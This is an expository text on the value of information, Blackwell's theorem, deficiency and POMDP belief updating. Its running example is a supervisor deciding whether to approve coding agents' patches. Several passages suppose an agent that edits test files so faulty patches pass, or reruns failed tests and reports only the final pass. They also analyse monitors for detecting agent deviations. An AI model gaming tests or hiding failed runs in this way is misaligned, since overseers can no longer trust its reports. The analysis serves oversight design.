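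Randomising can also raise the expected reward when an agent with no memory makes a series of decisions. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which two squares look the same to the agent. If the agent always makes the same move on those squares, it loops and never reaches the reward, but it can escape by choosing east or west at random. The argument about averages fails here because each move also affects which squares the agent visits next. The paper proves that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness such an agent needs.

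### Paying for a closer look

Suppose a full review by an engineer shows for certain whether a patch is correct. Without a review, the supervisor approves every passing patch and loses 4 on one in seven, so reviewing a pass is worth 4/7, or about 0.57. Reviewing a fail is worth about 0.33, because one failing patch in three is correct and would otherwise be rejected. If each review reduces the payoff by 0.40, the supervisor should review only the passes.

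| Patches reviewed | Payoff before review costs | Cost of reviews | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fails only | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Passes only | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In general, a review is worth the smaller of the *q* forgone by rejecting the patch and the 4(1 − *q*) lost by approving it. A review is worth the most at *q* = 0.80, where the supervisor has no reason to prefer either verdict. At a price of 0.40, the best plan is to reject patches with *q* below 0.40, approve those above 0.90, and review the rest. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the same pattern in medicine. Once a rapid test is available, the single treatment threshold splits in two, and the test makes sense only between them, where its result could change the decision.

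Scrutiny should go where the remaining mistakes have the highest expected cost, which depends on both how often they happen and what each one costs. These can be the cases that look least suspicious. The usual verdict on a failing report is wrong one time in three, against one in seven for a passing report, but a mistake on a pass costs four times as much. The expected cost is therefore higher for passes, so the engineer's time is better spent reviewing them. Most of these reviews will find nothing wrong, but they are still worth doing by the rule in *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018), which compares the cost of information with its expected value before anyone sees the result.

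Real reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range in which a review is worthwhile. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives the corresponding thresholds for imperfect tests, which are common in tuberculosis care. If the engineer never rejects a correct patch but misses three in ten faulty ones, reviewing a pass is worth 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.40, so a review that costs 0.40 only breaks even. All these figures assume that the reviews do not change the agent's behaviour, but they may if the agent is trained on the verdicts.

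### When merged situations are almost alike

Many views merge only situations that differ slightly, so the loss should be small. Abel and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning. In their setting, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. The optimal value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If every action's optimal values in any two merged states are within ε of each other, the best policy for the merged problem loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² when the agent uses it in the original problem.

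The proof has three parts. Merging shifts the estimated value of an action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the true best, because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. The agent may repeat a mistake of this size at every time step, and adding up the discounted mistakes gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound requires the values of all the actions to be close, a much stronger condition than sharing a best action. It also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and it weakens quickly when future rewards matter a lot. With γ = 0.95, as in the paper's experiments, the bound equals 800ε, while no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so it is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. In the taxi experiment, the policy kept its full value until ε reached about 0.025, then deteriorated sharply because the merged states no longer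 held the information needed to complete the trip. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, the decline was gradual. The bound doesn't help with the patches either, because approving earns 1 in A and −4 in B, the widest gap the payoffs allow.

*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) separates two sources of error when a planner merges states into a cell: the states have different values, and they must share an action. For passing patches, the counterpart of the second is the difference of 4/7 between the average payoff with the right verdict in each situation (6/7) and the payoff of approving them all (2/7). This is exactly what a review of a passing patch is worth. The paper's algorithm uses estimates of action values to decide which parts of a map to show in finer detail and which to merge again.

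Abel and colleagues assume that the planner already knows how the original problem works. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent must instead learn this through the merged view, its samples may not be independent, because the hidden state inside a cell can depend on what happened earlier. Most guarantees for this kind of learning require independent samples. Starre and colleagues prove a replacement guarantee for cells whose states have similar rewards and transitions. Without such similarity, a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad.

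### If nobody knows how common B is

All the expected payoffs above depend on the probability of B, which is probably the number the supervisor knows least about. More test reports would not help to estimate it, because A and B look the same in all of them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls this an identification problem, one that remains however large the sample. He criticises the common habit of "incredible certitude", which is filling such gaps with exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions.

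Published estimates of how often coding agents' passing patches are wrong fall on both sides of 20%, the rate at which the verdict on a pass changes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent were wrong but passed. *UTBoost* (2025), apparently the audit behind the 28.4% figure mentioned earlier, found that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong in another version of the same benchmark. The 28.4% and 15.7% figures cover only tasks with inadequate tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, just under 20%.

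Those stricter tests, from *SWE-ABS* (2026), can be wrong too. In 53 of 500 tasks, the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution, and the designers had to revise or remove them. In a manual check of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, so much of what B stands for in practice is ordinary error, not cheating.

But the supervisor may not need an exact figure. At a price of 0.40, reviewing every pass is best whenever between 10% and 60% of passing patches are faulty, and all the estimates above except 7.8% fall in that range. A rough range can also make a cautious rule less extreme. If the supervisor is confident that the faulty share is between 5% and 30%, the average payoff from approving a pass is between 0.75 and −0.50. Under maximin, the supervisor still rejects every pass, but under minimax regret, the supervisor now approves 60%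 of them instead of 20%.

Reviewing a random sample of passes would narrow the range further. If 20% or more were faulty, 14 correct patches in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so a short run of clean reviews is good evidence that approving passes is worthwhile. Rare disasters require far more reviews. If a faulty patch did 9,999 times as much harm as a correct one did good, approval would be worthwhile only if fewer than one in 10,000 were faulty, and reaching the same level of confidence would take about 30,000 clean reviews. Few supervisors could do that many. In such cases calculation alone cannot settle whether to approve, and a worst-case rule or a view that reveals the dangerous situation is easier to defend than a guessed probability.

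Even a worst-case rule requires a list of what might happen. Manski notes that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has thought of. A supervisor who had never imagined that a faulty patch could pass would assume that a passing report meant A, and every rule described here would then lead that supervisor to approve.

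## Comparing two views: Blackwell's theorem

The value of a view depends on the payoffs and on how common each situation is, so a supervisor choosing between two views may have to repeat the calculation for every task. This is unnecessary when one view is at least as good as the other for every task and every set of probabilities. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) showed that this happens exactly when someone with the better view can imitate the worse one by adding noise.

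### Experiments and garblings

Statisticians call a noisy view an *experiment* and write it as a table with a row for each situation and a column for each signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal in that situation, so every row adds up to 1. If the view is noiseless, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose only two situations matter, a faulty patch and a correct one. An automatic monitor raises an alarm on 90% of faulty patches and 20% of correct ones, but a bad connection flips each reading with probability 0.1 before the supervisor sees it.

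| Patch | Alarm (original) | No alarm (original) | Alarm (after flips) | No alarm (after flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The supervisor sees an alarm on a faulty patch if the monitor raised one and the connection transmitted it correctly, or if the monitor raised none and the connection flipped the reading. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the other entries follow in the same way. This is matrix multiplication, so if *P* is the original table and *K* is the noise table, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the table after the flips is *Q* = *PK*.

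*Q* is a *garbling* of *P* if *Q* = *PK* for some table of probabilities *K*. *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) explains this as someone who has *P* looking at its signal and drawing a substitute signal at random according to *K*. The same *K* must apply in every situation, because noise that depended on whether the patch was faulty would itself carry information about the patch.

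The supervisor cannot undo the flips. The only table that turns *Q* back into *P* is the inverse of *K*, whose rows are (1.125, −0.125) and (−0.125, 1.125), and its negative entries cannot be probabilities. The flips also leave the supervisor less certain whether a patch is faulty. If half of all patches are faulty, an alarm from the original monitor raises the probability of a fault to 82%, and no alarm lowers it to 11%. After the flips, the figures are 76% and 20%. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, garbling any signal can only pull beliefs back toward where they started.

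### The theorem and its proof

Blackwell's theorem states that *P* has at least as high a value as *Q* for every set of actions, every set of payoffs and every prior (the probabilities of the situations before any signal arrives) if and only if *Q* is a garbling of *P*. In that case, *P* *dominates* *Q*.

One direction of the theorem follows from imitation. Suppose *Q* = *PK*, and take any policy for someone who sees *Q*. A supervisor who sees *P* can draw a substitute signal from *K* and apply the same policy to it. In each situation, the substitute has the same probabilities as a real signal from *Q*, so the supervisor takes each action with the same probability as someone who sees *Q* and does equally well on average. The best policy for *P* therefore does at least as well as any policy for *Q*.

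The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for only two situations in 1951, then proved the general case in a second paper two years later. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) gives a simpler proof, and Demuynck gives one in the same style.

The proof describes each policy by a table of the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose *P* is at least as good as *Q* for every task, including tasks in which the actions are the signals of *Q* and the supervisor has to name one. Someone who sees *Q* can name the signal that appeared, and the table for that policy is *Q* itself. If someone who sees *P* can produce the same table with some policy *K*, then *PK* = *Q*, so *Q* is a garbling of *P*.

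It remains to show that such a policy exists. The tables that a supervisor can produce from *P* form a closed, bounded set, which is convex because the supervisor can choose between any two policies at random. If *Q* lay outside this set, a flat surface would separate *Q* from the set. The equation of that surface gives a number for each action in each situation, and the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities in the table, is higher for *Q* than for any table in the set. If these numbers are the payoffs and all situations are equally likely, someone who sees *Q* earns more than anyone can earn with *P*, which contradicts the assumption.

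The payoffs in this argument may not resemble those of any real task. The choice of prior hardly matters, though, as long as every situation has some chance of occurring, because rescaling the payoffs then has the same effect as changing the prior. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) fixes the prior and the set of actions and varies only the payoffs.

The theorem assumes that one person makes the decision and uses each view as well as possible. When several people each hold part of the information, comparing views requires a different kind of garbling, which de Oliveira also covers.

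### Why most views are not ranked

For noiseless views, dominance is the same as refinement. If view *v* separates every pair of situations that view *w* separates, then *w* is constant on each cell of *v*, so the supervisor can work out *w*'s signal from *v*'s without adding noise. Conversely, if *w* is a garbling of *v*, then two situations with the same signal under *v* have the same probabilities for the signals of *w*. Since *w* is noiseless, they also have the same signal under *w*, so *w* cannot separate any pair that *v* merges.

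There are 15 ways to group four situations into cells, giving 105 pairs of different views. In 45 of these pairs, one view refines the other, so the pair is ranked. But 27 of those 45 include either the view that separates all four situations or the one that separates none. Without these two views, 78 pairs remain, and only 18 are ranked. Kosenko (2021), in *Algebraic Properties of Blackwell's Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness*, remarks that most noisy experiments are not ranked either, and that this is perhaps unsurprising, since people with different preferences may value information differently.

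In the example with four kinds of patch, suppose the supervisor can add one of two things to the test report. A record of edited test files would separate A (a real fix) from B (edited tests). A server status report would separate C (a fix that does not work) from D (a correct patch that failed because a server was down). Neither view refines the other, so each must be better for some task. Changing only the penalty for approving a faulty patch is enough to change which view is better.

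| Cost of approving a faulty patch | Test report only | With file record | With server status | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The file record keeps the supervisor from approving B, and the server report keeps the supervisor from rejecting D and missing a payoff of 1. B and D are equally likely, so the file record is better when approving a faulty patch loses more than 1, and the server report is better when it loses less. If D were more than four times as likely as B, the server report would be better even at a loss of 4, provided the supervisor would still approve on a pass and reject on a fail with the test report alone.

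One monitor can be better than another at detecting every kind of fault without dominating it. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, considers monitors that name the actual fault with some probability and otherwise issue a random report. When nothing is wrong, the report is always random. Suppose the random report is "no fault" 10% of the time and each of two faults 45% of the time. The strong monitor names fault 1 with probability 0.40 and fault 2 with probability 0.80, while the weak monitor does so with probabilities 0.39 and 0.10. Liu shows that the weak monitor is not a garbling of the strong one.

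It is easy to find a task where the weak monitor is more useful. Suppose the three situations are equally likely, and shutting the system down gains 2 under fault 1, gains 1 under fault 2 and loses 3.2 if nothing is wrong. With the strong monitor, shutting down has a negative expected payoff after every report, so the monitor is worthless. With the weak one, shutting down is worthwhile after a report of fault 1, and the monitor is worth about 0.10. This supervisor needs evidence that either fault is present. Because the strong monitor identifies fault 2 so well, its report of fault 1 largely rules out fault 2, which would also have justified a shutdown.

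### One known task, or many unknown ones

A supervisor with a single known task can calculate the value of each view and choose the view with the higher value, even if neither dominates the other. A dominated view may do just as well for that task. For example, at a cost of 4, a signal that showed only whether the patch was of type A would be worth 0.60, the same as the test report and file record together, although it reveals less.

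If the tasks are not known in advance, only dominance guarantees that one view will never turn out worse. Without dominance, the supervisor can still compare how much worse each view could be than the other. Suppose only the loss from approving a faulty patch is uncertain. The file record is then the safer choice, because it is never more than 0.05 per patch worse than the server report, while the server report is 0.50 per patch worse than the file record once that loss reaches 6.

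But this conclusion depends on the list of tasks. If the supervisor may also have to decide which failed tests to rerun, the file record does not help, because C and D still look the same. A list of possible losses would not have shown this.

Blackwell's theorem gives a good reason to keep detailed records when nobody knows how people will use them. Liu observes that a supervisor can degrade a rich monitoring log, but may be unable to use a poorer log to reproduce every policy the rich one allows. A company can produce a pass-or-fail summary from complete logs later, but it cannot determine from the summary alone which files the agent edited. The theorem leaves out the resources needed to collect and read the extra detail, so a dominated view can still be the better choice.

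### Measuring how far a view falls short

When *Q* is not a garbling of *P*, it may still be close to one. The *deficiency* of *P* relative to *Q*, a measure associated with the statistician Lucien Le Cam, is the error that remains after choosing the noise table *K* that imitates *Q* as closely as possible. In the finite form that Liu gives, it is

δ(*P*, *Q*) = min over *K* of max over *s* of Σₓ |*Q*(*x* | *s*) − (*PK*)(*x* | *s*)|.

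For each situation *s*, the sum adds the differences between the real and imitated probabilities of every signal *x*. The maximum is the sum for the situation where the imitation is worst. The deficiency is 0 when *Q* is a garbling of *P*, and it is at most 2.

Deficiency also limits how much payoff a supervisor can lose by having *P* instead of *Q*. If the best and worst payoffs differ by *r*, a supervisor with *P* can get an expected payoff within *r*δ/2 of that of any policy based on *Q*, in every situation. This is because half of the sum is the probability that the imitation puts on the wrong signals, and each unit of misplaced probability changes the expected payoff by at most *r*.

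For the supervisor with the bad connection, the best imitation of the original monitor keeps every alarm and turns about 2% of the other readings into alarms. The deficiency is about 0.152. If a correct guess about the patch scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0, the bad connection therefore lowers the expected score by at most 0.076. A supervisor who expects about 80% of patches to be faulty loses this much. One who expects half to be faulty loses 0.07, guessing right 78% of the time instead of 85%.

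QuantEcon searches by computer for the best imitation in another pair of experiments, using a slightly different measure of distance. The error is practically zero in one direction and 0.144 in the other.

Deficiency is less useful for comparing the file record and the server report. Each view merges two situations that the other separates, and an imitation can do no better than guess between them, so the deficiency is 1 in both directions. With payoffs from −4 to 1, this limits the loss to 2.5, but the two values differ by only 0.30 at a cost of 4. Deficiency is based on the worst situation and ignores how rare B and D are.

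Kim and Obara (2024), in *Weighted Garbling*, measure the shortfall as a proportion by asking whether one view always provides at least a fixed fraction of the other's value. Value here means the improvement over having no information. Suppose one monitor is always available and right 80% of the time, while another is right 90% of the time but gives no reading in half of all cases. Neither dominates the other. By their method, the second monitor is worth at least two thirds as much as the first in every task. When there are only two situations, a view with finitely many signals is guaranteed to provide some positive fraction of another view's value if the most extreme beliefs it can produce are at least as extreme as the other's. No such guarantee exists for the file record and the server report, because each is worthless for some task where the other helps.

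Kosenko goes further and gives each experiment a single number, its distance from full information, so that every pair with equally many signals and situations is ranked. For two situations and two signals, the number is the sum of the two error rates. The original monitor scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A more cautious monitor that raises an alarm on 60% of faulty patches and 5% of correct ones scores 0.45, so it ranks lower. But if false alarms do much more harm than missed faults, the cautious monitor is better. A complete ranking has to settle such disagreements, and this one does so by weighting the two error rates equally.

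### Comparisons for a limited class of tasks

Many supervisors know what kind of decision they will face but not the exact payoffs. For example, a supervisor who can only approve or reject has two actions. In *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, Chen (2025) works out when one view is at least as good as another for every two-action task. To test this, sort the situations into two groups, assign weights within each group, and compare the views as if each group were a single situation. One view must dominate the other for every grouping and every choice of weights. With only two situations, this condition is the same as Blackwell's order, but with three or more it is easier to satisfy.

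The difference can be large. Suppose exactly one of three components is broken, and each is equally likely to be. The first monitor identifies the broken component 99% of the time and otherwise shows nothing. The second always names one of the two working components, chosen at random. A technician who has to pick a working component to keep running will always pick correctly with the second monitor. With the first, the technician has to guess 1% of the time, and a third of those guesses will be wrong. The first monitor therefore does not dominate the second, and would not even if it showed nothing only once in a million cases. However, Chen shows that the first monitor is at least as good as the second for every two-action task, as long as it shows nothing at most half the time.

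Another approach uses a natural order among the situations. In 1988, the statistician Erich Lehmann pointed out that Blackwell's order fails to rank some pairs that seem easy to rank. Take two thermometers that could face any temperature, one with an error spread evenly over ±1 degree and the other with an error spread evenly over ±1.5 degrees. The first looks better, but no added noise can turn its error into that of the second. (An error of ±2 degrees would be possible, by adding or subtracting one degree on a coin flip.)

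Lehmann's order does rank them. For a given temperature θ, a reading *y* on the worse thermometer has the same percentile as the reading θ + (*y* − θ)/1.5 on the better one. Lehmann's condition requires this matched reading to rise with θ when *y* is fixed, and it does. The order assumes that higher readings are always better evidence for higher temperatures. It applies to tasks where, once a rise in temperature makes a higher action better than a lower one, further rises never make it worse again. Chen drops the assumption about readings, but the comparison then covers only two-action tasks of this kind and tasks whose values are sums of the values of such two-action tasks.

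### Paying a worker for what the employer can measure

A supervisor may also use a signal to influence someone's behaviour. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström studied an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on other measurements. Workers who dislike risk want higher average pay if their income depends on luck, so the employer should not tie pay to irrelevant noise. Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an additional signal is worth using in the contract exactly when it adds information about the worker's action beyond the existing signals. If *x* is the existing signal and *y* the new one, *y* is worthless when the pair (*x*, *y*) is a garbling of *x* alone.

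A signal can meet this condition even if it reveals nothing about effort on its own. Suppose a salesperson's sales equal effort plus demand, each either 0 or 1. Sales of 1 could mean effort in a weak market or no effort in a strong one. A market report that gives demand is unrelated to effort, but the employer can subtract demand from sales to find effort exactly. By contrast, a second clerk's error-prone copy of the sales figures would only add risk. A server status report is useful for much the same reason as the market report. The agent did not cause the outage, but knowing about it changes what the supervisor can infer about the patch from a failed test.

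Blackwell's theorem does not apply directly here. In the standard model, the employer can already predict what the worker will do under a given contract, and uses the signal to make pay depend on the action. Chen proves that if one measurement system is at least as good as another in the weaker order for two-action tasks, the employer can use it to induce any given action at no higher expected cost.

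The proof assumes that the worker's utility from pay must lie between a floor and a ceiling. Any promised utility in that range equals the expected utility of some lottery between the floor and the ceiling, so the proof can treat a contract as a policy with two actions, giving the floor or giving the ceiling. With a better system, a new contract can give each of the worker's actions the same expected utility as the old one did, which leaves the incentives unchanged. A further argument shows that the cheapest suitable contract costs no more than before.

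Most earlier comparisons of this kind, including the economist Son Ku Kim's from 1995, treat effort as a single continuous quantity and rely on the "first-order approach", which checks only whether the worker would gain from small changes in effort. Chen notes that this shortcut is valid only in very special cases, and the new result does not use it. The new result assumes that the worker dislikes risk, that the employer does not mind it, and that rewards and punishments are bounded.

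### Repeated readings

Two views that are not ranked after one reading may become ranked after several. Blackwell proved that if *P* dominates *Q*, any number of independent readings from *P* dominate the same number from *Q*. He also asked whether *P* must dominate *Q* if two independent readings from *P* dominate two from *Q*.

It does not hold in general, and the order can change with more readings. Suppose half of all patches are faulty. One monitor reveals the truth half the time and otherwise shows nothing, while another always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time. After one reading, a supervisor guesses right 75% of the time with the first monitor and 90% with the second. Neither monitor dominates, because the second is more accurate here but only the first ever gives certainty. After ten independent readings, the supervisor is wrong about once in 2,050 patches with the first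 monitor and once in 1,120 with the second. Each new reading from the first monitor halves the chance of error, while each new reading from the second multiplies it by about 0.6 in the long run.

Moscarini and Smith ranked views by this factor in 2002. For any task with finitely many actions, the view with the smaller factor is eventually better, but how many readings this takes depends on the task. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) studies a stricter order. *P* dominates *Q* in large samples if there is a single number of readings after which *P* is at least as good as *Q* for every task.

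For two situations, they find the exact condition, apart from borderline cases and views whose evidence can be arbitrarily strong. It uses the *Rényi divergences*, which measure how different the signal probabilities are in two situations, 0 and 1:

*R*ₜ = (1/(*t* − 1)) log Σₓ *P*(*x* | 1)ᵗ *P*(*x* | 0)¹⁻ᵗ.

Here *t* is any positive number other than 1, and the divergence at *t* = 1 is the limit as *t* approaches 1. Larger values of *t* give more weight to rare but strong evidence. *P* dominates *Q* in large samples exactly when *P* has the higher divergence for every positive *t*, in both orderings of the two situations.

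The condition is necessary because each divergence measures how well a view does in one particular task, and repetition never changes which view has the higher divergence, since *n* independent readings have *n* times the divergence of one. The proof that the condition is sufficient compares how likely the two views are to give unusually strong or weak total evidence over a long series of readings. It gives a number of readings that is always enough, although Mu and colleagues say it is far larger than necessary.

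The same condition determines whether there is an independent source that, when added to both views, would make one dominate the other. Whether two views are ranked can therefore depend on what else the supervisor can see. But repeating noiseless views still does not help.

With three or more situations, the problem is harder. Mu and colleagues derived a similar set of necessary conditions and conjectured that they were also sufficient. In September 2026, Liu disproved the conjecture with two experiments that have three situations and two signals. In an example about AI agents, the three situations are honest work and two kinds of deviation.

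| Situation | Signals of *P* | Signals of *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| First deviation | 1/5, 4/5 | 2/5, 3/5 |
| Second deviation | 4/5, 1/5 | 11/15, 4/15 |

*P* separates every pair of situations more sharply than *Q* and meets all the conjectured conditions. But if the two deviations are equally likely, their average under *P* is (1/2, 1/2), the same as for honest work, so one reading from *P* reveals nothing about whether the agent deviated. Liu supposes that letting the agent continue is worth 2 if it was honest, that an audit is worth 1 if it deviated, and that the three situations are equally likely. The value of *P* is then 2/3, and the value of *Q* is 32/45, or about 0.71.

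More readings make *P* better at detecting deviations, but *P* never comes to dominate *Q*. For any sequence of *n* signals, divide its probability under each of the two deviations by its probability under honest work. If *Q* were a garbling of *P*, the pair of ratios for each *Q* sequence would be a weighted average of the pairs for *P* sequences. The two ratios for any *P* sequence multiply to 0.64ⁿ, so the pairs all lie on one curve that bends away from the axes, and any average of different points on this curve lies above it. The ratios for the *Q* sequence that contains only the second signal also multiply to 0.64ⁿ, so its pair lies on the curve and would have to match the pair for some *P* sequence. This would require 16ᵐ = 9ⁿ for some whole number *m*, which is impossible when *n* is at least 1.

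The proof assistant Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has verified this argument and the proof that the pair meets the conjectured conditions. The paper's separate theorem about infinitely many situations has only a conventional proof. Liu also identifies cases where the conjectured conditions do work. In one, two audits measure the same underlying quality and differ only in how often they flip the result. The audit with fewer flips then dominates the other after any number of readings.

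## Memory and repeated observation

Rerunning failed tests will often show whether the fix is bad (C) or a server was down (D), as long as the supervisor remembers the first result and combines it correctly with the second. But rerunning passing tests never reveals that the test file was edited (B). This difference follows from the rule for updating a belief.

### Updating a belief

The standard model for such decisions is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). At each step the world is in a state that the decision maker does not see. The decision maker acts, the state may change, and a signal arrives. Spaan defines a POMDP by its states, actions, signals, payoffs and two tables of probabilities. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′, and *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of signal *o* when action *a*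 has led to *s*′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the world got there.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, derive the update from Bayes' rule. Suppose the decision maker gives each state *s* probability *b*(*s*), takes action *a* and then sees *o*. The world could have reached *s*′ from any earlier state, so the probability that it is now in *s*′ is the sum of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*) over all *s*. Multiplying this by *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) gives the probability of reaching *s*′ and also seeing *o*. Dividing by the total probability of *o* makes the new beliefs add up to 1:

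*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

Their first example is a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, in which the agent can tell only whether it is on the goal, square 2. It starts on square 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability. If it moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have started on square 1, so it is now either on square 1, having come from 0, or still on square 3, where a wall stopped it. If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, it must be on square 3. The agent has seen the same signal throughout but has worked out where it is by remembering its own moves.

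Beliefs can also become less certain. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 squares with three identical doors. Each move takes it three, four or five squares, and its door sensor is right 90% of the time. After sensing a door twice in a row, the robot can infer its position fairly well from the spacing of the doors. It then moves again and senses plain corridor, as it would in most squares. Its belief spreads out again because it does not know exactly how far it went.

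### Why the belief can replace the history

When the model is known, a decision maker needs to store only its current belief, not the full record of actions and signals, which would grow without limit. The future depends on the past only through the current state, and the belief contains everything the history reveals about that state. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for the next signal and the same expected payoff for every action. After the same action and signal, they also lead to the same new belief, so the argument applies at every later step, and knowing which of the two histories occurred cannot improve any plan.

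Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, presents these two facts as theorems and adds that in practice the belief is usually unknown. Computing it requires the two probability tables and a list of states that omits nothing relevant to the future.

Much less than the full belief is often enough. In another problem from Cassandra and colleagues, a person must choose between two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Under the best plan they computed, the person keeps only a running count of how far one side leads the other, listens until the lead is two, and then opens the door on the other side. At that point the probability that the tiger is on the indicated side is about 97%, whether the person has heard two sounds or twenty.

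### Rerunning the tests

In the patch example, the four situations do not change between runs, so the supervisor does not need to sum over earlier states. It only has to multiply the probability of each situation by the probability of the new result in that situation, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. After one failure, C has probability 0.20/0.30 = 2/3 and D has 1/3. Suppose that a rerun never passes in C but passes with probability 0.9 in D, because the server has usually recovered. After a second failure, the products are 2/3 × 1 for C and 1/3 × 0.1 for D, a ratio of 20 to 1, so the probability of D falls to 1/21. If the rerun passes instead, only D remains possible.

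| Reports so far | A: real fix | B: edited tests | C: bad fix | D: server down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fail, fail | 0 | 0 | 20/21 | 1/21 |
| Fail, pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten passes | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

Rerunning each failing patch once recovers 90% of the patches in D and raises the expected payoff per patch from 0.20 to 0.29, before any deduction for the reruns. Fully reviewing every failing patch would raise it only to 0.30.

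The last two rows are identical because the tests pass every time in both A and B. Each new signal multiplies the odds of one situation against another by the ratio of the signal's probabilities in the two. **Looking again can separate two situations only if some signal is more likely in one than in the other.** Enough independent looks will then separate them as reliably as the supervisor likes. If no such signal exists, every ratio equals 1 and the odds don't change, so for A and B they stay at six to one however often the tests run. The supervisor then needs a different kind of look, such as opening the test file.

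How much a third failure lowers the probability of D depends on whether the reruns are independent. If each rerun in D has a 90% chance of passing regardless of earlier results, a third failure lowers the probability of D from 1/21 to 1/201. But if a server that is still down at the second run will stay down all day, a third run that day will fail in both C and D, and the probability of D stays at 1/21. The POMDP can represent this dependence by treating "server down" and "server working" as separate states, with a probability of moving from one to the other.

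The supervisor also has to remember the failures. Suppose that a bad fix passes 5% of the time by luck, which is plausible for code whose behaviour depends on timing. If a patch passes on the first rerun, the probability that it is correct is 90%, enough to approve it under the 80% threshold. If it fails the first rerun and passes the second, the probability is only 49%. The latest report is a pass in both cases, but the supervisor should approve the patch only in the first. An agent that reruns a failed test up to ten times and reports only the final pass would hide this difference, and a patch reported this way would be correct only about 55% of the time.

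### A random rule that beats every fixed one

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give a small example of what an agent loses by having no memory. The agent moves between two rooms that look exactly alike. Action 1 takes it from the first room to the second, and action 2 takes it from the second to the first. Each move to the other room earns 1, while an action taken in the wrong room leaves the agent where it is and loses 1.

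An agent that sees only the current room and always responds in the same way can only choose action 1 every time or action 2 every time. At best, it changes rooms once and then bumps against the wall forever. If each step of delay multiplies a payoff by 0.9, for example, its total is 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that flips a coin at every step has an expected total of 0, so the random policy beats both deterministic ones. An agent that remembers its last action does far better by alternating between the two actions. At worst, its first attempt fails and all the others succeed, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8. With full information, the total would be 10.

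Remembering one action is enough because action 1 always leaves the agent in the second room, wherever it began. The signal never changes, so the state can be worked out from a log of the agent's actions but not from a log of signals alone. When actions change the situation, the rule about looking again applies to whole sequences. Two starting points or two sets of events can be told apart if some sequence of actions makes some sequence of signals more likely under one than under the other. Even when the signals don't differ, known actions can bring the world into a known state.

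Singh and colleagues prove that the gap between the best fixed policy and the random policy can be arbitrarily large, as can the gap between the random policy and full information. Randomness is a poor substitute for memory in bigger problems. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum objects that a random policy degenerates into a random walk when many states look alike, and that acting at random may be too dangerous where a wrong action does harm.

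### Learning where to look

So far the decision maker has known the model. The early experiments on perceptual aliasing studied agents that had to learn from rewards while their view merged different states. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* first demonstrates the problem on a row of eight squares with a reward of 5,000 at the right-hand end. The agent's view merges the third and sixth squares. Moving right is best in both, so a rule based on the merged view could still choose the best move every time.

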